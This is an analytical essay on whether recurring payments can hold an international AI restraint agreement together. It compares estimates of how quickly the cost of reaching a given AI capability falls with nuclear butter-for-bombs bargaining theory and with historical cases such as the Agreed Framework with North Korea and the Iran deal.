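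Other uses, such as help in making a biological weapon, keep their value when someone else has a better model. A system that can reliably reproduce a known software vulnerability also keeps its value, unless defenders have fixed the vulnerability. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even misuse has competitive aspects, such as how many targets attackers can reach and how quickly they adapt to active defenders. Better models may help defenders more than attackers, but Pilz and colleagues doubt this is true in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped design.

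Domestic economic use is similar. A model that helps doctors read scans saves them as much time even if rival countries have a better one.

Most governments would want AI for both kinds of reason. Suppose that 60 of the original 100 comes from rank and halves each year, while the other 40 is permanent. With penalties of 20, the gain from reneging becomes positive at about month 17, reaches about 21 in year four, and then settles at 20, which is the permanent value minus the penalties. The moving frontier reduces the temptation to renege by three quarters. Penalties would have to be at least as large as the part of the value that does not depend on rank to deter the state permanently.

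### The argument that cheap models catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) challenge the assumption that large investors stay meaningfully ahead. They argue that returns to additional compute diminish so strongly that "meek" models, which are trained or run on a small budget, will approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially.

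They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. With *C* operations of training compute, used as efficiently as possible,

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

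Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at the same sum and increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms that improve by 2.8. The small developer's effective compute, meaning its operations adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's 14-fold. The difference in loss after *t* years is

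1070 × [(3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)]

where *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations. The formula gives these results:

| Years | Small developer's budget | Leader's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $1,000 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

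The leader pulls ahead for a little over three years. Then it approaches the floor, where even enormous spending has little effect, and the small developer starts to catch up. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years.

Followers who run models that others have trained catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times larger, trained with about a hundred times as much compute. In commercial data from 2025, they found that cheap models were converging on the best ones. Their evidence on training budgets was inconclusive, and one rough comparison suggested that the gap was constant or growing.

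If the argument is right, a state could renege cheaply and come close to the frontier instead of lagging years behind it. The option to renege would then keep its value even as others advanced. But this conclusion depends on what loss measures. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it applies to models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its own attempts and can go beyond imitating human text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss after initial training does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers whose models have similar loss after initial training could therefore end up with finished models that differ greatly in capability.

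### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three proponents of the original argument, later showed that its result depends on how performance is measured. They compare two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. If the performance measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the performance gap between the developers always shrinks to zero in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is an extremely slow rate.

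Their analysis of long tasks shows that a small improvement in a model's accuracy on each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that errs on 0.1% has the same chance at about 693 steps. A cheaper model will soon be good enough for a government that needs only short tasks that a person then checks, but the leader's advantage may keep growing if the government wants to automate months of weapons research.

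Chess combines the two cases. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the most powerful computer has no advantage over a phone when the opponent is human. In a match between two programs, the stronger one may still win.

Convergence can also take a long time. Even where a measure has a limit, the gap between leaders and followers widens at first, and it may still be widening when a state decides in year three whether to break an agreement. Followers catch up more slowly if leaders keep their best methods secret, but Fogelson and colleagues find that they still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops altogether.

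Restrictions on compute can achieve no more than this delay for capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed threshold, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

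## The view that recurring payment can hold a bargain, and the nuclear record

In the earlier worked example, a state stayed in an agreement for as long as it received annual payments. The example did not explain why the payer would keep paying once it had the restraint it wanted. Governments have traded concessions for nuclear restraint since at least the 1960s, and research on nuclear weapons offers an answer.

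### How a butter-for-bombs agreement works

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models repeated bargaining between a rising state and a declining one. The rising state can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would let it demand more. The declining state can offer concessions to prevent this, or threaten war. Spaniel finds that under some conditions the declining state immediately offers concessions in line with what the weapons programme is worth, and the rising state immediately accepts.

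A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the deal lasts. Suppose the two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The rising state receives 30 while it is unarmed and would receive 50 with nuclear weapons. Building them takes a year and costs *K*, and both states discount the future at 5%. If the declining state adds a yearly payment *y* to the 30, weapons would bring the rising state a further 20 − *y* a year from next year onwards, which is worth (20 − *y*) ÷ 0.05 today. The rising state will hold off as long as this is no more than *K*, so the smallest payment that works is

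*y* = 20 − 0.05*K*

If the weapons cost 200, the payment is 10. The rising state then gets 40 a year and spends nothing on weapons. The declining state keeps 60, which is 10 more than it would keep against an armed rival.

The declining state keeps paying even while its rival is unarmed. Withholding a payment would save it 10 in the first year, but the rival would then expect no more money and would build, leaving the declining state worse off by 10 in every later year, a loss worth 200 today. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on Spaniel's model, describes how the payer compensates the rising state in each period and the rising state compensates the payer by staying unarmed. Neither has to trust the other's goodwill, because each would lose by stopping.

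### When a state has to be paid

Payment is unnecessary if the declining state can credibly threaten a preventive war, because the rising state foresees the attack and does not build weapons. In the example, an armed rival would cost the declining state 20 a year, worth 400 today, so it would fight to stop the weapons if the war cost it less than 400. Payment is also unnecessary if the weapons would cost the rising state more than they would bring it, such as 500 for benefits worth 400. Payment is needed when war would cost the declining state more than 400 and weapons would cost the rising state less than 400.

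A falling development cost can therefore turn a state that nobody had to pay into one that needs paying.

| Cost of building | Annual payment needed | Payer's later loss if it stops | Does the payer keep paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | – | No payment needed |
| 400 | 0 | – | No payment needed |
| 300 | 5 | 300 | Yes |
| 200 | 10 | 200 | Yes |
| 100 | 15 | 100 | Yes |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | Yes, barely |
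| 10 | 19.5 | 10 | No |

The price of restraint rises as the cost of the weapons falls, but it never exceeds 20 a year, the most the weapons could bring. The table treats each cost as permanent. A state that expected the cost to keep falling would prefer to wait, as in the earlier example, so the payments could start later, but the same limit would apply.

The deal fails at the bottom of the table because the payer would be giving an unarmed rival almost as much as an armed one. Below a cost of about 19, the payer does better to save one year's payment and let the rival build. According to Duck of Minerva, a payer that loses interest in concessions may also attack, so the rising state benefits from its nuclear option only if the cost is "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive".

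How far the cost can fall before the payer stops paying depends partly on how long the weapons take to build. If they took a month instead of a year, the payer could save only one month's payment before it faced an armed rival, so it would keep paying until the cost fell below about 1.7.

Whether a bargain holds depends even more on whether the weapons do damage that benefits nobody. In the example so far, the payer loses only what the rising state gains, so a bargain saves only the cost of building. Suppose the weapons also exposed the payer to accidents and theft, a harm worth 5 a year. It would then lose 25 a year to an armed rival and would rather pay 20, even if the rival could build for nothing. Supporters of an AI agreement believe that frontier development endangers everyone. If the payer shares that belief, a bargain can survive however far costs fall. But the payer would also have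 a stronger motive for war, and would now accept one costing up to 500.

### Why a state might make its own option more expensive

In a talk summarised as *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), Spaniel argued that raising the cost of building weapons often benefits both sides, including the state that might build them. The example reproduces this result. If weapons cost 10, the payer refuses to pay and the rising state builds. In present value, the rising state's income is then worth 1,020 after paying for the weapons, and the payer's is worth 1,070. If the cost rises to 20, the payer prefers to offer 19 a year. The rising state's income is then worth 1,029 and the payer's 1,071. Together they gain 10, the amount the rising state would otherwise have spent on weapons.

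A state with a cheap route to frontier AI could likewise gain by dismantling some of its chips, if the payer responded with a better offer. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) concludes more generally that a shift in power never leads to war if two states know each other's capabilities and can negotiate over the sources of their power. States have created demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes to avoid such wars.

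Spaniel shows that a bargain fails if the potential builder expects to lose its ability to build. The payer cannot credibly promise to continue its concessions, because it will stop them once the other state can no longer build. The other state foresees this and builds while it can. A state offered yearly payments for its restraint on AI would have the same worry if the agreement also required it to scrap its chip factories and let its engineers disperse.

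Uncertainty can also cause a bargain to fail. Suppose the payer in the example does not know whether weapons would cost its rival 300 or 100. An offer of 15 a year would satisfy the rival in either case, but an offer of 5 would be enough only if the cost were 300. The payer does better on average by offering 5 unless it thinks the chance that the cost is 100 is above 70%. It may therefore offer 5 knowing that the rival might build. Estimates of how fast AI training costs fall vary widely, so a payer could easily offer too little.

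In Bas and Coe's theory, states are most likely to reach a deal when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or close to success, and unlikely to in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it, whereas an early deal relies on sanctions. A state that expects the generous late offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme. Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the history of nuclear deals. Falling costs in AI would strengthen the reason to hold out, since a state would come closer to success each year even without effort, so an early offer would have to include later increases in payment.

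### Cheaper centrifuges, fewer bombs than expected

The nuclear record shows what happened when a dangerous technology became cheaper. The difficult step in making a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp of how much easier enrichment became. An early facility used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

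A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope needed for weapons. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development and formerly secret British and American studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that other countries would find it extremely hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Countries had become more capable, while the technology had hardly changed.

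Even so, few of them built weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, counted nine states that had tested or built a nuclear weapon by 1995. Three had done so in the first decade after 1945, two in each of the next two decades and one in each of the two after that. South Africa had destroyed its six or so bombs, and Argentina and Brazil had ended their programmes. Kincade called it a paradox that the drive for nuclear weapons had declined while the technical barriers to acquiring them eroded.

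Part of Kincade's explanation is that a prototype had become easier to build while a usable nuclear force had become harder to field. A government that needs the force gains little from a cheap prototype. A state that trains a frontier model cheaply but lacks the chips to run it widely would have a similar problem. Kincade also thought that domestic politics and other countries' experience discouraged governments from seeking nuclear weapons.

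His evidence ends in 1995, and some of it soon looked too hopeful. He listed India and Pakistan as countries that had stopped short of deploying nuclear weapons, but both tested them in 1998. North Korea tested one in 2006. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have them.

Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, estimates that more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as have done so, and argues that agreements explain the difference. But many capable states may not have needed an agreement because they did not want the weapons. Kemp, interviewed in MIT News' *3 Questions*, suggested that most were satisfied with having the capability in case they needed it later. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped there. He attributed their restraint to norms against nuclear weapons and to strong economic and security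 ties with countries such as the United States, which building weapons would have put at risk.

Those ties look much like recurring compensation, even if nobody negotiated them as payment. They bring benefits every year, and the United States could reduce those benefits if an ally built a bomb. The record fits Spaniel's theory, but it also fits the simpler view that most governments never saw enough use for the weapons. It does show that the cost of nuclear weapons can fall steeply without a matching rise in the number of states that build them.

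### Capability as a bargaining chip

Some governments clearly did bargain with the prospect of nuclear weapons. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency observed that several allies had used it to put pressure on the United States, and predicted that more states would follow. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) lists Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea, which wanted military assistance and defence commitments, and Japan, which wanted Okinawa back. Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia later made demands too.

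Volpe argues that such a state has to be close enough to a weapon for its threat to be believable, but that the closer it gets, the less others believe its promise to stop. Its bargaining position is strongest in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", which it enters when it first becomes able to produce fissile material. Further progress brings diminishing returns, because the state must accept more intrusive or burdensome measures to prove its restraint. Nuclear programmes also become harder to redirect as they mature.

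This complicates the payment table. In Spaniel's theory, a cheaper weapon raises the price of restraint, but in Volpe's, greater capability also makes the restraint less believable, so the payer may be unwilling to pay the higher price. Nuclear states usually moved through the Goldilocks zone by their own decisions and could stop in it. A signatory to an AI agreement could leave the zone without doing anything, as cheaper chips and published algorithms shortened its path to the frontier. It might have to accept tighter limits every few years to keep its promise as credible as it was at signing.

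Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), an earlier study of Japan, North Korea and Iran, notes that domestic politics can help a promise last. Japanese governing coalitions came to depend politically on the country's non-nuclear status. In Iran, by contrast, factional conflict undermined the government's promises for years. Volpe advises the United States to compensate its allies for giving up their nuclear ambitions and then keep its defence guarantees in force, since they are part of the compensation.

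### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The best-known attempt to pay an adversary in stages was the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, whose spent fuel contained plutonium, and a plant to extract that plutonium. It was also building two larger reactors. The United States offered North Korea replacement energy and better relations.

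| Stage | North Korea's obligations | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freeze the reactors and the plutonium plant under international inspection | Heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year |
| With a significant part of the new reactors complete | Comply fully with inspections, including of its past nuclear activity | The key nuclear components |
| On completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the frozen facilities | Two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material |

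The United States also promised assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and both countries agreed to reduce trade barriers and move towards normal diplomatic relations.

The design used both forms of compensation. The oil came in recurring shipments, which the United States could stop at short notice. The reactors were a large benefit that North Korea would receive only near the end, after it had given up most of its leverage. Even that benefit could have been partly withdrawn, because North Korea would have depended on foreign suppliers for the reactors' fuel.

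North Korea froze the Yongbyon facilities, and inspectors remained there for eight years. According to Volpe, officials in Washington knew that the regime's survival depended for a time on the energy imports, which gave it a strong reason to comply. The oil arrived, but often late because Congress was reluctant to fund it. An international consortium took charge of building the reactors, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the estimated $4.6 billion. The consortium poured the first concrete in August 2002, when the first reactor should have been nearly finished. Washington eased few sanctions before 2000, and the two countries never opened their planned liaison offices.

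Meanwhile, North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied this. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. The consortium suspended oil deliveries in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

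American critics say North Korea broke the bargain by starting its enrichment programme while the oil was still arriving. North Korea blamed the United States, citing the delayed reactors and the lack of diplomatic relations. Both accounts are compatible with Spaniel's theory, in which a state builds weapons if it expects the payments to stop or to be too small. The theory fits events after November 2002 more closely, because the payments ended and plutonium production resumed within months.

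The centrifuge matters more for AI. The negotiators had concentrated on large reactors that satellites could see. North Korea then pursued a second route to the bomb, using centrifuges, which were smaller and easier to hide, and the freeze on the reactors did nothing to stop it. An AI agreement that paid a state to keep its largest data centres idle would run the same risk if new algorithms made smaller ones sufficient.

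A second bargain was harder to make. In February 2007, after the nuclear test, North Korea agreed to disable its facilities in exchange for the equivalent of a million tonnes of oil. It did part of the work, but talks over how to verify its declarations broke down the following year. Volpe contrasts North Korea's reluctance to disable the programme in 2007 with its willingness to offer assurances in 1994, when it was less capable.

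### The payer's own promise

In other cases, the payer's reliability came into doubt. Libya gave up its enrichment equipment in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that the Libyan deal had been a trick to disarm the country before an attack. Whether or not the equipment would have saved Gaddafi, Libya had given up its means of responding if the other side changed its mind, which is the situation Spaniel warns of.

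In the 1990s, Ukraine transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, other compensation, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine may have given up less than it seems, since Kincade dismissed the idea that it could have made realistic use of the warheads, but it could not take them back when Russia broke the promise.

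Iran kept more of its capability under the agreement it signed with six world powers in 2015, which limited its enrichment and its stock of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. As in the theory, the payer stopped and the recipient resumed its programme. The threat of losing the benefits had restrained Iran, but the risk that Iran would resume did not keep the United States in the agreement. The United States later resorted to force. With Israel, it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026.

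Payment has lasted longer where the payer had its own reasons to continue. The cases in Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb* include Egypt, South Korea, Australia and Japan. Egypt has received American aid every year since its 1979 peace treaty with Israel, and the United States values that peace for reasons largely unrelated to Egyptian nuclear weapons. Japan relies on an American defence guarantee, and the American bases there also serve American strategy in Asia. A promise to continue a benefit is more believable when the payer would itself lose something by ending it than when the payer has to find the money in each year's budget.

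### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The cost of enrichment fell slowly enough for diplomacy to adjust. Kemp dates the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. In the payment table, the payment needed for restraint rises from zero to three quarters of its maximum as the cost falls by a factor of four. That takes 27 years if the cost falls by 5% a year, but 15 months if it falls by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for algorithms. The Iran deal took about two years to negotiate. An AI agreement would need to schedule payment increases from the start, because the parties could not renegotiate fast enough.

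AI also has far more civilian value than nuclear weapons. A country that wants nuclear electricity can buy reactor fuel abroad, and a bomb adds nothing to its economy. Frontier AI might speed up a country's research and automate much of its work. This raises the payment a rising state would want for restraint, but not the amount its rival would be willing to pay. Suppose AI would bring the rising state 30 a year at home, on top of the 20 it could extract from its rival. Once development was cheap, it would want nearly 50 a year to hold back, while the rival would still lose only 20 by refusing to pay. A cash bargain would then fail unless the rival also feared other harm worth at least 30 a year.

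Payment in kind could narrow that gap, because access to an existing model may be worth much more to the recipient than it costs the provider. But a fixed model is a poor form of recurring compensation when costs are falling. If a model that cost $1 billion to train could be reproduced three years later for $13.5 million, as in the first example, the threat to withdraw access would by then have lost most of its force. The compensation would shrink in value each year even if the provider kept its promise. The provider could offer newer models only if someone were still developing them, which an agreement that also bound the leaders would prevent.

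Rented computing capacity would hold its value better. The recipient needs computers to run any model, including one it trained itself, and the price of computers falls more slowly than the cost of training a model to a given capability. The machines would also stay abroad, so they would not help the recipient break the agreement as long as the provider checked how they were used.

Every country that wants a bomb has to produce its own fissile material, and inspectors can watch a centrifuge being crushed. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. If a payer failed to restrain one state, many others might therefore acquire the same capability. Only a few dozen states ever built the facilities to produce fissile material, according to Volpe, and they did so over decades. But if the cost of training a model fell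 by a factor of four each year, many governments could become able to demand payment within a short period, and they would learn from each payment how much restraint was worth.

The payer would also have to promise more than the United States promised North Korea, whose oil deliveries were to level off at a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the annual payment needed to keep a state compliant rose from 1.2 to 3.1 between the fourth and fifth years. A legislature that resented paying for a constant quantity of oil would find it harder to accept a bill that more than doubled in a year while the other state's restraint looked the same, and it would be tempted to refuse just as that state's option became cheap to use.

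A government could commit itself to future payments to some extent. It could give the recipient a fixed share of the tax on AI profits, so that payments grew with the industry and needed no yearly vote. A halt to frontier development might slow that growth, however. Several countries could share the payments, so that one could leave without ending the bargain. The third-party deposit that Justen suggests would also help, but at 5% interest the deposit would have to be 400 to guarantee 20 a year, and the weapons in the example were worth only that much.

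## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The worked examples so far assumed that development costs fall by a factor of about three or four each year. Published estimates vary far more widely, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year for training compute alone. A payer would need to know which is right. In the nuclear example, the payment needed for restraint would reach three quarters of its maximum within 15 months if costs fell threefold each year, but in four months if they fell sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because some researchers count the operations in a training run, while others record what customers pay for an answer.

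### The price of computation

Better hardware contributes the smaller and steadier part of the decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of computation. Computation therefore takes about six years to get 13 times cheaper, which means a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much of it each year (the sixth root of 13). Heim and Pilz found almost the same rate, 1.4, for AI hardware between 2006 and 2021. Their figure is probably safer for AI chips, because Roodman and Bye compare AI with computing in general, but the choice makes little difference to the results below.

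Counting operations may understate how much newer chips help with running models, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity had therefore become nearly 1.8 times as useful for running agents. These figures don't account for price, however, and the newer chips may cost more.

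### How much less computation a training run needs

The longest record comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues assume the same rate in their draft agreement.

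The study covers a period when pre-training used nearly all training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the share at 90–99% when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers have since come to rely on later stages of training (post-training), distillation, and text generated by other models. Measuring only pre-training leaves out most of the savings from these methods, so a factor of three is probably too low for recent models.

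A later study found a higher rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve the problem that most tests are useful for only a year or two before models master them. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much a model gains from additional compute and *b* measures the quality of its methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of models that Meta had published: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models in the same family share their training methods, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in capability. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same improvement from compute alone would have to multiply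 its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

This result depends on a value of *k* estimated from only twelve models. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. Additional compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so by the formula, better methods account for more of the progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues doubted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine.

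Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the "teacher" model. That makes sense in a study of algorithms, but a state that wanted to break an agreement cheaply could distill a model that someone else had paid to train. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. If it improves faster for large ones, which they consider possible, a factor of six would be too low at the frontier.

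### The dispute over catch-up efficiency

MIRI measured how much less compute others need to reach a capability after one developer has reached it. This "catch-up" rate is closer to what a state would face when considering whether to renege, and it can exceed the rate at which leaders improve their own efficiency. A follower already knows that the capability is achievable, may have learned some of the leader's methods, and can train on the output of stronger models.

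The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. Their capability scores come from an index that averages ten tests, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and their training compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. For each of several scores on the index, MIRI identified every model that had reached the score with less compute than any model before it, and drew a trend line through them. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction in compute each year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. After considering other evidence, MIRI estimated an overall reduction of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200.

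The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better and took about a tenth as much compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone study, objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people in the field believe that these models made up for mediocre methods with enormous amounts of compute. When another developer matches such a model with far less compute, part of the saving comes only from avoiding the first developer's waste. Shah suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

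Grok 3 shows how large the distortion can be. It was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and had apparently taken much less compute to train. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week, but the trend for this score implied that the compute requirement was falling 30,000-fold a year.

In reply, MIRI repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, while the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. For three scores whose trends included neither model, the yearly reduction was between about 16 and 26. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but noted that removing two data points still changed the average considerably. The exchange therefore gives more reason to doubt the figure of 60 than the figure of 16.

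Shah worried more broadly about the method because its results varied so much. In a version restricted to the most reliable compute estimates, the yearly reduction ranged from a factor of 1.15 at one score to more than 19,000 at another. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them for the tests or because the questions had leaked into their training data. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, so they need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer.

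Errors in the compute estimates tend to exaggerate the decline, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate. An early version of the analysis produced a factor of about 200, largely because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. The analysis also omits models without a usable estimate. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute, and including it would have made the decline at that level less steep.

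Shah and MIRI ended up with similar estimates. Shah agreed that a factor of three was too low for catch-up. Both then forecast how much less compute it would take by September 2026 to match a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a year earlier. MIRI expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about a 13-fold one, though Shah thought this measure would overstate genuine catch-up. The Rosetta Stone study had also tried this direct method in an appendix, but considered it unreliable. It found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. A factor of 10 to 20 therefore has more support than 60 for a skilled developer that is free to learn from others.

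### The price of running a model

Inference costs are easier to study than training costs because companies publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collects prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and calculates what it cost to run each model on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions; a mock version of an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair software. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive to use because they produce so many tokens, so the paper multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens each model used.

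Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. Looking only at models with downloadable weights helps isolate the contribution of algorithms. Any company can offer such a model to customers, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. For these models, the cost of a given score fell about threefold a year after adjusting for the fall in hardware prices.

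The rate varied with the level of performance. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. The evidence on software is weak because it consists of 21 prices for 19 models and is compatible with no decline.

Roodman and Bye used more recent data to track the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the price fell 47% each quarter, which compounds to the factor of 13 a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates this trend from 2023. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

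The price of a new level of performance falls fastest at the beginning. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the slowdown is steady, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no competitor offers. If development costs followed the same pattern, a payer would have to raise its payments fastest just after signing, when both parties might still consider the terms new.

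A government can't infer the cost of building a model from the price of using one. The seller has already paid for the training and sets its price according to the market. The price can fall without technical progress if a competitor appears or investors are willing to bear losses. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in the price of models with middling science scores. They found no such drop among downloadable models, and suspected that competition was the cause.

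Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. They may train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost, or train a large model first and distil it into a small one. A state that wanted to reproduce the distilled model independently would have to pay to train the large one too. Reasoning models make the opposite trade, achieving more with a given amount of training but costing more per answer.

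The cost of running a model still affects the cost of developing one. Reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts at each kind of task, and the developer pays to run the model for every attempt. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, cheaper inference lowers the cost of development more.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, so researchers have had to estimate it from outside. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. He still considered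 compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

A run of 10^26 operations is not especially expensive by industry standards. It would occupy about 3,200 H100 chips for a year at top speed. Those chips would cost $100 million at the 2025 price used in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, roughly $31,000 each. At a more realistic 40% of top speed, the chips needed would cost $250 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026, so most of that evidently went on other things, such as experiments and serving customers. A government that could afford only the final run would still lack what the company had learned from its experiments.

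Kaplan also provided evidence that capability can rise without better pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are imperfect because the companies measure prediction on different data and the tests used different settings. They still support the suspicion that a study of pre-training alone misses much of the recent progress.

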